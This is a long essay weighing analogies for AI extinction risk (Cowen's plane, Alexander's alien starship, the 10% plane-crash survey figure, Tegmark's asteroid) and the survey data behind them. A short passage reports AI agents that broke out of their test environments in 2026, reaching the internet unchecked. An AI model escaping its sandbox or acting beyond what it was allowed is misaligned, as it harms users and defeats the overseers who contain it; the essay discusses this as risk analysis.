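Cowen's main evidence is historical. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People did no better at predicting the effects of fire or fossil fuels. Yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility,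 but so is any other future a person might describe, so he thinks its being on a par with the rest shouldn't impress anyone much.

He also explains why clever people come to think otherwise. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything blows up than to describe how a complicated society will hold together. The longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they get. He is especially scornful of nine-part arguments built on concepts from old posts on LessWrong, a web forum where people developed much of the case for AI risk.

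Cowen then raised an objection to his own view, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argued that the calm is ending anyway, that AI at least offers large benefits in return for the upheaval, and that China may get there first if America waits. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. "So we should take the plunge", he wrote, though he supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

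### Three readings and a starship

Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog) reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of the argument and offered three guesses at what Cowen meant. To test them, he imagined that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No sensible person would conclude that the ship was harmless just because nobody knew what to expect.

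On the first reading, Cowen is relying on a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases. Very few things threaten to wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep the probability we assign to extinction very low. But no starship has ever approached Earth, and nobody has built an AI more intelligent than humans, so there is no base rate for what either would do.

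People can always look for a broader reference class. Alexander suggests that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0%. He then counters that a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older one was wiped out every time, which gives about 100%. LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with a new one. Alexander agrees with them that people should avoid it, because defending a choice of class takes as much argument as answering the original question.

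Both of his classes have faults. *Australopithecus* did not set out to build *Homo habilis*, and some of the older species may have died out for other reasons or interbred with their successors. The problem with the list of inventions is less obvious. However dangerous inventing was, the list would never include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it.

Even taken at face value, neither class justifies a credence of exactly 0% or 100%. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will be a disaster as

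(disasters so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

For the inventions this is 1/102, or about 1%, and for the species it is 13/14, or about 93%. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and 10% sure that it belongs with the species, should put the chance of disaster at about 10%. The 90% is made up, so this isn't a serious estimate, but it shows that thinking that AI probably belongs with the inventions is not enough to make the risk negligible.

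The second reading is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%. Alexander applies this to the ship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. They might be long dead, or they might kill everyone. If every outcome gets the same probability, the probability of extinction depends on how finely someone divides the list.

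| How the list is divided | Harmless outcomes | Deadly outcomes | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aliens kill everyone or they don't | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The six harmless outcomes above, plus killing everyone | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| The same, with "study us" split into ten fields of study | 15 | 1 | 6% |
| The same again, with killing split into ten methods | 15 | 10 | 40% |

Every row reflects the same knowledge about the aliens. Splitting an outcome should divide its probability among the parts without changing the total. If "study us" has a probability of 1/7, ten equally likely fields of study should have 1/70 each, and the chance of dying should stay at 1/7.

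Cowen might reply that he never meant the shares to be equal, only that each specific scenario is improbable. That is true, but the total risk of extinction can still be high, because many different scenarios lead to it. For example, forty scenarios in which AI kills everyone, each with a probability of 0.5%, add up to a 20% risk if no two of them can happen together.

On the third reading, a claim that nobody has proved is treated as having no chance of being true. Alexander's example is the early days of COVID-19, when doctors said there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. Alexander thinks people who lack evidence either way have to make a best guess. His own was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean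 33%, 5% or 1%.

### Did Cowen argue from ignorance?

In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation". He said it ignored his point that AI is "all happening anyway", his China argument, historical reasoning generally, and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations where nobody can state the odds. In *Open Thread 270*, Alexander linked to this response and his own answer, and told readers to reread the original post because he and Cowen disagreed about what it said.

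Cowen has a point. Alexander inserted his own words, "therefore, it'll be fine", between passages of Cowen's post and left out the plane, China and the support for alignment work. Cowen had predicted a large absolute amount of bad disruption but thought the good would considerably outweigh it.

Cowen also argued that long chains of reasoning deserve little weight, which is a better argument than any of the three readings. If a nine-part argument for catastrophe needs every part to be true, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 39% chance of being right. If each part is 80% likely, the chance falls to 13%. People who find every step convincing often forget to multiply the probabilities, and Cowen is probably right that they forget more readily when the story ends in disaster.

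But a 13% chance of extinction is still terrifying. To bring it down to 1%, each of the nine parts would have to be only about 60% likely, and Cowen doesn't go through the parts to show that they are that unlikely. Refuting the nine-part argument would also remove only one way of reaching the conclusion. The people watching the starship can worry without such an argument, because they know that something very powerful is coming and don't know what it wants.

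Cowen also argues that going ahead with new technology has paid off on the whole. He could know this while knowing nothing about a particular technology, just as a publisher can have no idea which novels will sell and still know that publishing novels is profitable. But a good record is weak evidence against rare disasters. Suppose each major invention brings a benefit of 1 but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10, which far outweighs the benefit, yet there is a 37% chance that the first hundred inventions would all turn out well. The record is stronger evidence against larger risks, since at 5% per invention the chance of a hundred successes in a row would be about 0.6%. But applying even this evidence to AI assumes that AI is like earlier inventions, and that it doesn't matter that only survivors can look back.

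Knightian uncertainty doesn't help Cowen's argument much either. If nobody can state the odds, we can't calculate that the plunge is worth taking. A well-known rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, people would normally stay off the plane. Maximin stops favouring caution only if the worst outcome is just as bad for those who stay behind.

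Much therefore depends on Cowen's claim that AI is happening anyway, which he said Alexander had ignored. If Cowen is right, a country that holds back gives up the benefits and gains almost no safety, however large the danger. His reasons were that the models were popular, cheap to run and had military uses, that several institutions already had them, and that few people in Washington were panicking.

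These are reasonable grounds for doubting that anyone could have stopped AI in 2023, but they don't bear on whether it would be dangerous. In his answer, Alexander compared them to saying that China won't stop burning coal, which makes climate change harder to deal with but doesn't make it harmless. The claim is also a forecast about what governments will do. In March 2026, The Free Press introduced Cowen's article *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* by saying that it is tempting for the government to put the brakes on AI, but that America's enemies won't. That weakens the original claim, since a government tempted to brake might do so, and might look for ways to get its rivals to join in.

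Cowen has since been rather selective in his agnosticism. In a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he forecast that AI would raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. This prediction is much more specific than the claim that something powerful may go badly wrong.

EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also reports his view that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. By September 2026 he was challenging them to make predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and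 that it had paid off well. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, so even someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a boom should buy the shares.

### A ship that astronomers can see

The most important difference between the starship and AI is that astronomers have seen the ship, whereas in 2023 dangerous AI existed only in arguments. *AI risks* (2023), a blog post written as the exchange was ending, makes this objection well. It distinguishes things that are dangerous when left to themselves, such as smallpox, hippos and asteroids, from things that are dangerous only when people use them badly, such as knives and grand pianos. Computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without showing any sign of moving from the second group to the first. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk as if it had feelings, Microsoft easily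 stopped it.

This objection doesn't make the inference from ignorance to safety valid. Alexander uses the ship as a counterexample, which works whether or not AI resembles a ship. The astronomers haven't seen that the aliens are hostile either, only that they are capable.

The difference does matter if someone wants to use the starship to justify alarm about AI. A closer analogy for AI in 2023 would be an unfinished ship that several companies are building on Earth. It may never fly, and the builders can't say who would control it if it did. That is still worrying, but less so than a finished ship on its way. Alexander ended his post by joking that obstructionists and overactive regulators could now save the world, but his starship is no better an argument for stopping AI development than Russell's aliens were, since nobody on Earth can cancel the ship.

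The events of 2026 have weakened the objection. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) refers to OpenAI agents that broke containment during testing. In *Pick Your Poison*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed an AI that had hacked its way out of its test environment. He thought the model would have answered correctly within seconds if anyone had asked it whether this served the user, but that it never checked. So an AI system can now do harm that nobody told it to do, which is enough to include it on the same list as hippos.

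Mowshowitz also said that events had gone as people on LessWrong predicted, except that the precautions failed earlier and more stupidly than in anyone's story. Nobody had told the builders of the test environment to block internet access, and then nobody checked it for a week. This is awkward for Cowen, who had mocked LessWrong's old arguments as a guide to the future. But predicting that an AI will escape a badly built test environment is much easier than predicting that one will kill everyone, and the model Mowshowitz describes sounds reckless rather than hostile. We can't derive a probability of extinction from the incident. Sharp could, without contradiction, call anxiety about AI rational and describe ten days of public conversation about it in September as absurd and irresponsible.

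### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander argues that if you have no idea whether a statement is true, as with "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. In his view, anyone who gives another number is relying on something besides uncertainty and needs to say what it is.

The rule's answer again depends on how someone divides the possibilities, even though nothing favours the statement over its denial. Suppose that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, frumious or slithy. Someone who knows only this has no more reason to believe any one of the three than the others, and giving each 50% would make a total of 150%, so they should say one third. Yet someone who had heard only the word "greeblic" would say one half. Alexander found the same fault in giving equal shares to a hundred outcomes, but his own rule also gives equal shares, always to two outcomes.

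The rule wouldn't give 50% for AI in any case, because people understand the words "AI will kill everyone" and know a good deal about AI, companies and governments. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI himself, and says he reached 33% by thinking about the question a lot. A more modest version of his point still holds. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a low probability, though it doesn't justify a high one or 50% either.

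Someone who can't settle on a probability can still sometimes make a decision. Suppose they can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 50%, and that holding back would remove the danger. If the break-even probability is 0.5%, they should hold back, because every probability in their range is higher. If it is 60%, they should go ahead. Their ignorance matters only if the break-even probability falls inside the range, say at 20%. Then it is worth trying to learn more before they choose, if the ship is still far enough away to give them time.

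## The plane with a ten percent chance of crashing

Tyler Cowen asked whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. In the New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) posed a better-known version of the question. They asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard, and then whether they would still board. They cited a 2022 survey of over 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and wrote that half of them saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. They concluded that technology companies were in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane".

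The comparison was still widely used in late 2026. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a hypothetical flight on which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. On 30 November, the newsletter writer BrooklynDad_Defiant! used the comparison in a headline, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (2026).

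Harari and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't rush ahead with AI, just as a sensible person wouldn't board the plane. The 10% figure is the obvious feature of the analogy to check first.

### Where the number came from

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, so most of those who replied were not asked about extinction.

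One group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10%. Another 149 people answered the same question with "future AI advances" as the cause, and their median was 5%.

Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, complained that Harari, Harris and others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, were spreading a falsehood. Tegmark used the same survey for an analogy about an asteroid. The critics mainly object to the response rate. If 162 people answered and half of them said 10% or more, that half is about 81 people, or 2% of those AI Impacts contacted.

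Only part of the drop from 4,271 to 162 could bias the result. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw the question, so going from 738 to 162 only makes the result less precise, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on "half". Going from 4,271 to 738 is more worrying, because people decided for themselves whether to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, half of the respondents would correspond to only a quarter of the researchers.

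Harari and colleagues were also careless in giving the total number of respondents for a result that came from fewer than a quarter of them, and in describing the respondents as people behind the leading AI companies. Anyone who had published at either conference could be in the sample, including a doctoral student who had never worked for a company. "Half the engineers who built it" is therefore wrong, and "half of the aeronautics researchers who answered a survey" would be closer.

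Still, "half" was about right for the people who replied. On a broader question, which assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Another 25% put the chance at zero, like engineers in the story who think the plane is perfectly safe.

### Larger surveys

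AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues and paid them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people AI Impacts could reach. The answers on extinction had hardly changed.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
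|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the small sample in 2022 was not the problem. The response rate was still low, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no signs of a large distortion. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it hid the topic in the invitation and sent many reminders to avoid hearing only from people with strong views about AI risk.

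Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts' funding influenced how it framed the questions. Some of its money came from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that has backed campaigns about existential risk from AI. Funding alone isn't evidence of a bad question, but the framing clearly matters. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI of any kind, yet the surveyed researchers gave it a higher probability. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, since different people answered each question. Its other suggestion, that a specific story seems more likely than a vague one, is probably the better explanation, because the same thing happened in 2023 with several times as many answers.

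Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other improbable events. Researchers with mathematical training may be less suggestible, but it would be unwise to base conclusions on the difference between 5% and 10%.

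More recent surveys mostly show how much the results depend on who answers and what they are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and that the median answer beforehand was in the range of 40–60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so it was not a random sample.

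Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that when researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI professionals which one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the earlier surveys, because a researcher who puts extinction at 10% can still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In a 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

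### A warning from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. His reply, reproduced in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, said that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks are low.

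Hubinger's statement fits the plane story better than the survey does. He works for one of the builders, he means death rather than some other permanent loss of power, and he sets a deadline. The 2022 survey question set no deadline, so someone who expected a catastrophe in the year 2400 could also have answered 10%. But the story involves half the engineers, and Hubinger is only one, though Axios notes that prominent figures have given similar estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has said 10–20%.

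His warning also concerns an unfinished aircraft. Axios' story about Boeing includes this detail, which changes what a passenger should do. Someone who hears before takeoff that the *next* generation of aircraft may be deadly has no particular reason to leave the plane they are on, but they do have a reason to insist that the new one stay on the ground until Boeing can show that it is safe.

### An engineer's figure and a researcher's

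In Harari and colleagues' analogy, engineers give the 10% figure, and a passenger would naturally assume they had calculated it. Suppose a plane has three hydraulic systems, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours of flight, and the pilots lose control only if all three fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that should happen about once in a trillion hours. The engineer gets the 10,000-hour figure from tests and service records, and another engineer can check it.

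Even this kind of calculation depends on judgment. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than a hundred people died. The calculation multiplied each system's chance of failing, on the assumption that the systems would fail independently. But investigators could find out why that assumption was wrong, and engineers could then improve both the aircraft and the calculation.

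A surveyed researcher has far less to work with than an engineer, who can examine a pump. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as a product of the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He then asks what the hazard is, since "AI" is too vague to analyse. "Future AI advances" includes machines that nobody has designed, and their failure rate depends partly on what companies and governments do about them.

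A passenger wants to know how likely the plane is to crash *if they board it*, but AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause extinction. The answers therefore also account for the chance that dangerous AI never gets built and the chance that people prevent the disaster. A researcher might answer 1% because they are confident that governments will impose strict controls. If a government then cited the 1% as a reason not to impose them, the estimate would no longer apply.

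Hubinger's 10% and the survey results are therefore degrees of belief, whereas an engineer's failure rate rests on measured frequencies. But if the engineers admitted that they had never tested anything like this plane and that 10% was only their opinion, most people would be even less willing to board. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 couldn't have given a reliable probability of disaster either. So the 10% doesn't have to be a measured rate for the analogy to hold, but the people who give it do have to know something relevant.

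### Are such numbers worth stating?

Many people denied in September 2026 that Hubinger knew any such odds. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on over a century of data, and calls the odds of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of a research team gives a percentage, the public assumes it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI researchers have no earlier extinctions caused by AI to study. Gold objects only to putting made-up numbers in warnings, not to the warnings themselves.

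In *The contagion of fear*, the engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that experts hold the public's trust and must be most careful when they raise an alarm. He draws this moral lesson from a prank in his first year at university, when he and some friends burst into a computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students tore out cables and lost work just before their final exams, and many still believed in the virus after the pranksters had confessed. Cantrill also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

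However, Cantrill knew that there was no virus, and nobody has shown that Hubinger disbelieves his own figure. The maxim is also hard to apply here. "AI will kill everyone by 2036" is an extraordinary claim, but Hubinger claims only to be less than 90% sure that it won't. Whether that is extraordinary depends on how sure a reasonable person would be before looking at the details, and the two sides disagree about that.

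Cantrill's technical argument is more useful than a complaint about numbers in general, because it gives reasons for a lower number. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, says that engineering takes more than intelligence because someone has to act in the physical world. He argues that robots can't yet do most of what the scenarios require, and that AI controls only the physical systems that people let it control. These reasons have less force against some of the dangers Axios lists, such as AI helping a malicious person design a biological weapon, because that person can do the physical work.

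Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who think people should plan only one stage ahead, made the most thorough attack on such estimates earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A physicist can calculate from a theory, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has a theory of how companies and governments will handle superintelligence. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters' judgments vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a proven record of predicting events such as elections and wars,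 gave 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, except that he never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If each forecasts a separate set of events, ranging from the nearly impossible to the nearly certain, a common scoring rule would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster. This overstates the difficulty, because the two give the same forecast for 99% of the events. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. But there aren't a thousand events like human extinction to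 test forecasters on, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for AI.

They direct their argument at governments. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who want to limit AI development must be able to justify the probability they rely on. This differs from the plane case because a passenger can refuse to board without explaining the decision to anyone, while a minister who grounds an airline has to explain it.

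In aviation, though, a manufacturer has to show that a new plane is safe before airlines may carry passengers in it. Harari and colleagues make the same point about drug companies, which have to test a medicine before they sell it. Under such a rule, "nobody can estimate the risk" would be a reason to keep the plane on the ground. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that AI development is a field of research, not a single product awaiting approval. That is a fair objection to a general ban, but it is weaker when a company wants to release a particular system.

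Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that people who consider the risk impossible to estimate can't be confident about what would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted the policies to do good if the risk is high as well.

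Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that assigning probabilities to rare events is useful and can help with policy. Numerical forecasts about AI progress can at least be checked against what happens. Numbers are also clearer than words. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, listeners could not have known she meant 15%. Gold's advice to warn people without numbers has the same drawback, since a "serious risk" could mean one in two or one in ten thousand.

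A company that builds superintelligence is acting as though the probability of disaster were below the break-even point, even if no one there has written down an estimate. Stating one lets outsiders challenge it.

Gold is still right about how people hear such figures. According to Axios, people inside a lab may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Hubinger marked his figure as an opinion by writing "I personally think", but headline writers can easily drop those words. A range and the main reasons behind it would have been more informative than ">10%" and harder to mistake for a measurement.

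### How far the number could fall

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to the passenger. If half the engineers say at least 10% and the rest say zero, the average is at least 5%, and no sensible person would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The averages in the surveys were higher, because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. On the question that produced the 10% figure, the mean in 2022 was 20.5%.

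Real airlines have recently had roughly one fatal accident for every five million flights, so a 10% risk is about 500,000 times the normal one. With roughly 100,000 airline flights a day around the world, it would mean about 10,000 crashes daily. American and European regulators require large airliners to be designed so that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Accidents are more common than that because pilots make mistakes and a plane has many parts that can fail.

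People will accept a higher risk than the one airlines offer, up to a point. Suppose a passenger values a trip at $500 more than staying at home and treats their own death as a loss of $10 million, a little below the value US government agencies place on preventing a death. The trip is then worth taking only if the chance of a fatal crash is below 500/10,000,500, or about 1 in 20,000. If the trip were worth $10,000 to them, perhaps because their daughter was getting married, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. A 10% chance is 2,000 times too high for the ordinary trip and 100 times too high for the wedding.

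Averaging the engineers' opinions may mislead. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but stresses that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates more influence. If half the engineers say 10% and the other half say one in a million, the simple average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 3,000. A single engineer who says zero would bring it to zero, even if all the others were almost certain of a crash.

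The simple average is the right one for a passenger who thinks that one half of the engineers is correct but can't tell which half. If nine of ten planes are perfectly safe and the tenth is certain to crash, someone who picks one at random is probably on a safe plane but still has a 10% chance of dying. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the engineers are making rough guesses about the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel out. With either average, the traveller with the $500 trip should not board.

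| How to interpret the estimates | Chance of a crash | Multiple of the traveller's limit of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the engineers say 10%, the rest say zero | 5% | 1,000 |
| The same, but worried engineers were three times as likely to answer | 2.5% | 500 |
| The same, but everyone who didn't answer would have said zero | 0.9% | about 170 |
| The median superforecaster is right | 0.38% | about 75 |
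| Half say 10%, half say one in a million, geometric mean of the odds | 0.03% | about 7 |

Sundin's objection therefore doesn't justify boarding the plane. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2022 survey thought the risk was zero, the average would still be almost 1%. Calling the figures unreliable doesn't justify boarding either, unless that gives the traveller some reason to think the true risk is below 1 in 20,000.

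The quality of the risk estimate might matter a great deal for AI, although the plane analogy makes it seem unimportant. The traveller accepts only a very low risk because an ordinary trip is worth very little compared with a life. If the benefits of superintelligence are large enough, the highest acceptable risk is greater for AI. Someone who set it at 3% would hold back in the first row of the table and go ahead in all the others. The decision could then depend on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond to the survey.

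### What the passenger doesn't have to decide

A passenger who refuses this flight loses an afternoon, because the airline already has safer planes. With AI, a safer version will exist only if somebody works out how to build it. Harari and colleagues seem to have this in mind, since they never say that humanity should give up AI for good. They want to "buy time" and to move at whatever speed gets the technology right. By the expected-loss formula, a year's delay that reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 8% is worthwhile if the losses from waiting are less than 2% of what the disaster would destroy. A year without any safety work would probably reduce that chance very little.

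Staying at the gate also protects the passenger completely, whereas someone who refuses to use AI would still be caught in any catastrophe, along with billions of others who never chose to take the risk. Sean Goedecke writes that many AI researchers expect the first lab to build superintelligence to be able to stop everyone else, so that "there are no draws in the AI race". Suppose a lab believes that the risk is 10% if it wins and 15% if a less careful rival wins. It will think that going ahead makes the world safer. But if three labs all believe this about themselves, at least two of them are wrong, and racing may make all three more dangerous. Stopping makes sense for such a lab only if the others can agree to stop too.

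The researchers in the 2023 survey evidently didn't think of AI as a plane they should refuse to board. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% chose a faster rate than the current one, 35% a slower rate, and 27% the current rate. Yet a large minority, and half on one question, had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They may not have taken their own numbers very seriously, or they may have thought the benefits justified the risk. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

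That is closer to most real decisions about AI than choosing whether to board. A government that requires companies to test their models, or pays for research on alignment, hopes to reduce the risk slightly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he is unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

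People don't need to agree that the risk is 10% to agree on a safety measure. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, someone who puts the risk at 10% expects it to save about 82 million lives, and someone who puts it at 1% expects it to save about 8 million. The first person might refuse to board the plane and the second would not, but both should support the measure if its cost is modest.

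But Gowers's 0.1% is an assumption, and it is harder to estimate than the risk itself. Nobody has measured how much an institute of mathematicians reduces the chance of extinction, and safety work could also backfire, for example by making a dangerous system look trustworthy enough to release. If there is a 60% chance that the work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises it by as much, the expected saving falls from eight million lives to about 1.6 million, which would still justify a great deal of mathematical work. If the chances were even, the expected saving would be zero, however dangerous AI might be.

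## The asteroid on course for Earth

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large inbound asteroid and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The analogy relies on the same survey as Harari and colleagues' plane, but unlike a passenger who can refuse to board, nobody can avoid a large enough asteroid. One might expect humanity to "shift into high gear with a deflection mission", Tegmark wrote. With AI he saw denial, mockery and resignation instead, as in the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, where scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet but can't compete with lobbyists and celebrity gossip.

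In the article he adapted from *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 and asks whether we would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He answers that there would be a worldwide emergency project to develop a defence, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

Russell and Tegmark recommend different responses. Russell wants researchers to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective people specify. Tegmark supported a proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which would give people time to agree on safety standards. He thought the first step was a broad public conversation.

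Russell's and Tegmark's asteroids also counter different excuses. Russell's is certain to hit, so it only counters the idea that a distant danger can wait. Tegmark's may well miss, so it also counters the idea that a danger can be ignored until most experts think it likely. Tegmark uses it against several other excuses too. To the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from bias and job losses, he replies that nobody would keep quiet about a real asteroid to avoid distracting from climate change. Someone could still object that attention is scarce and this asteroid is imaginary, but they would be disputing the danger itself.

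### What astronomers did about 2024 YR4

Astronomers have had to deal with a real asteroid that would probably miss Earth. Borzych (2025) reconstructed the events for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, using 36 interviews and about 900 emails. A University of Hawaii telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Three centres calculated its orbit independently, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy. They found about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032.

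The chance kept rising as more observations came in, and by 28 January 2025 all three centres put it at 1% or more. The asteroid was an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, which is far too small to threaten humanity, but it could have devastated a city. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across, but it damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

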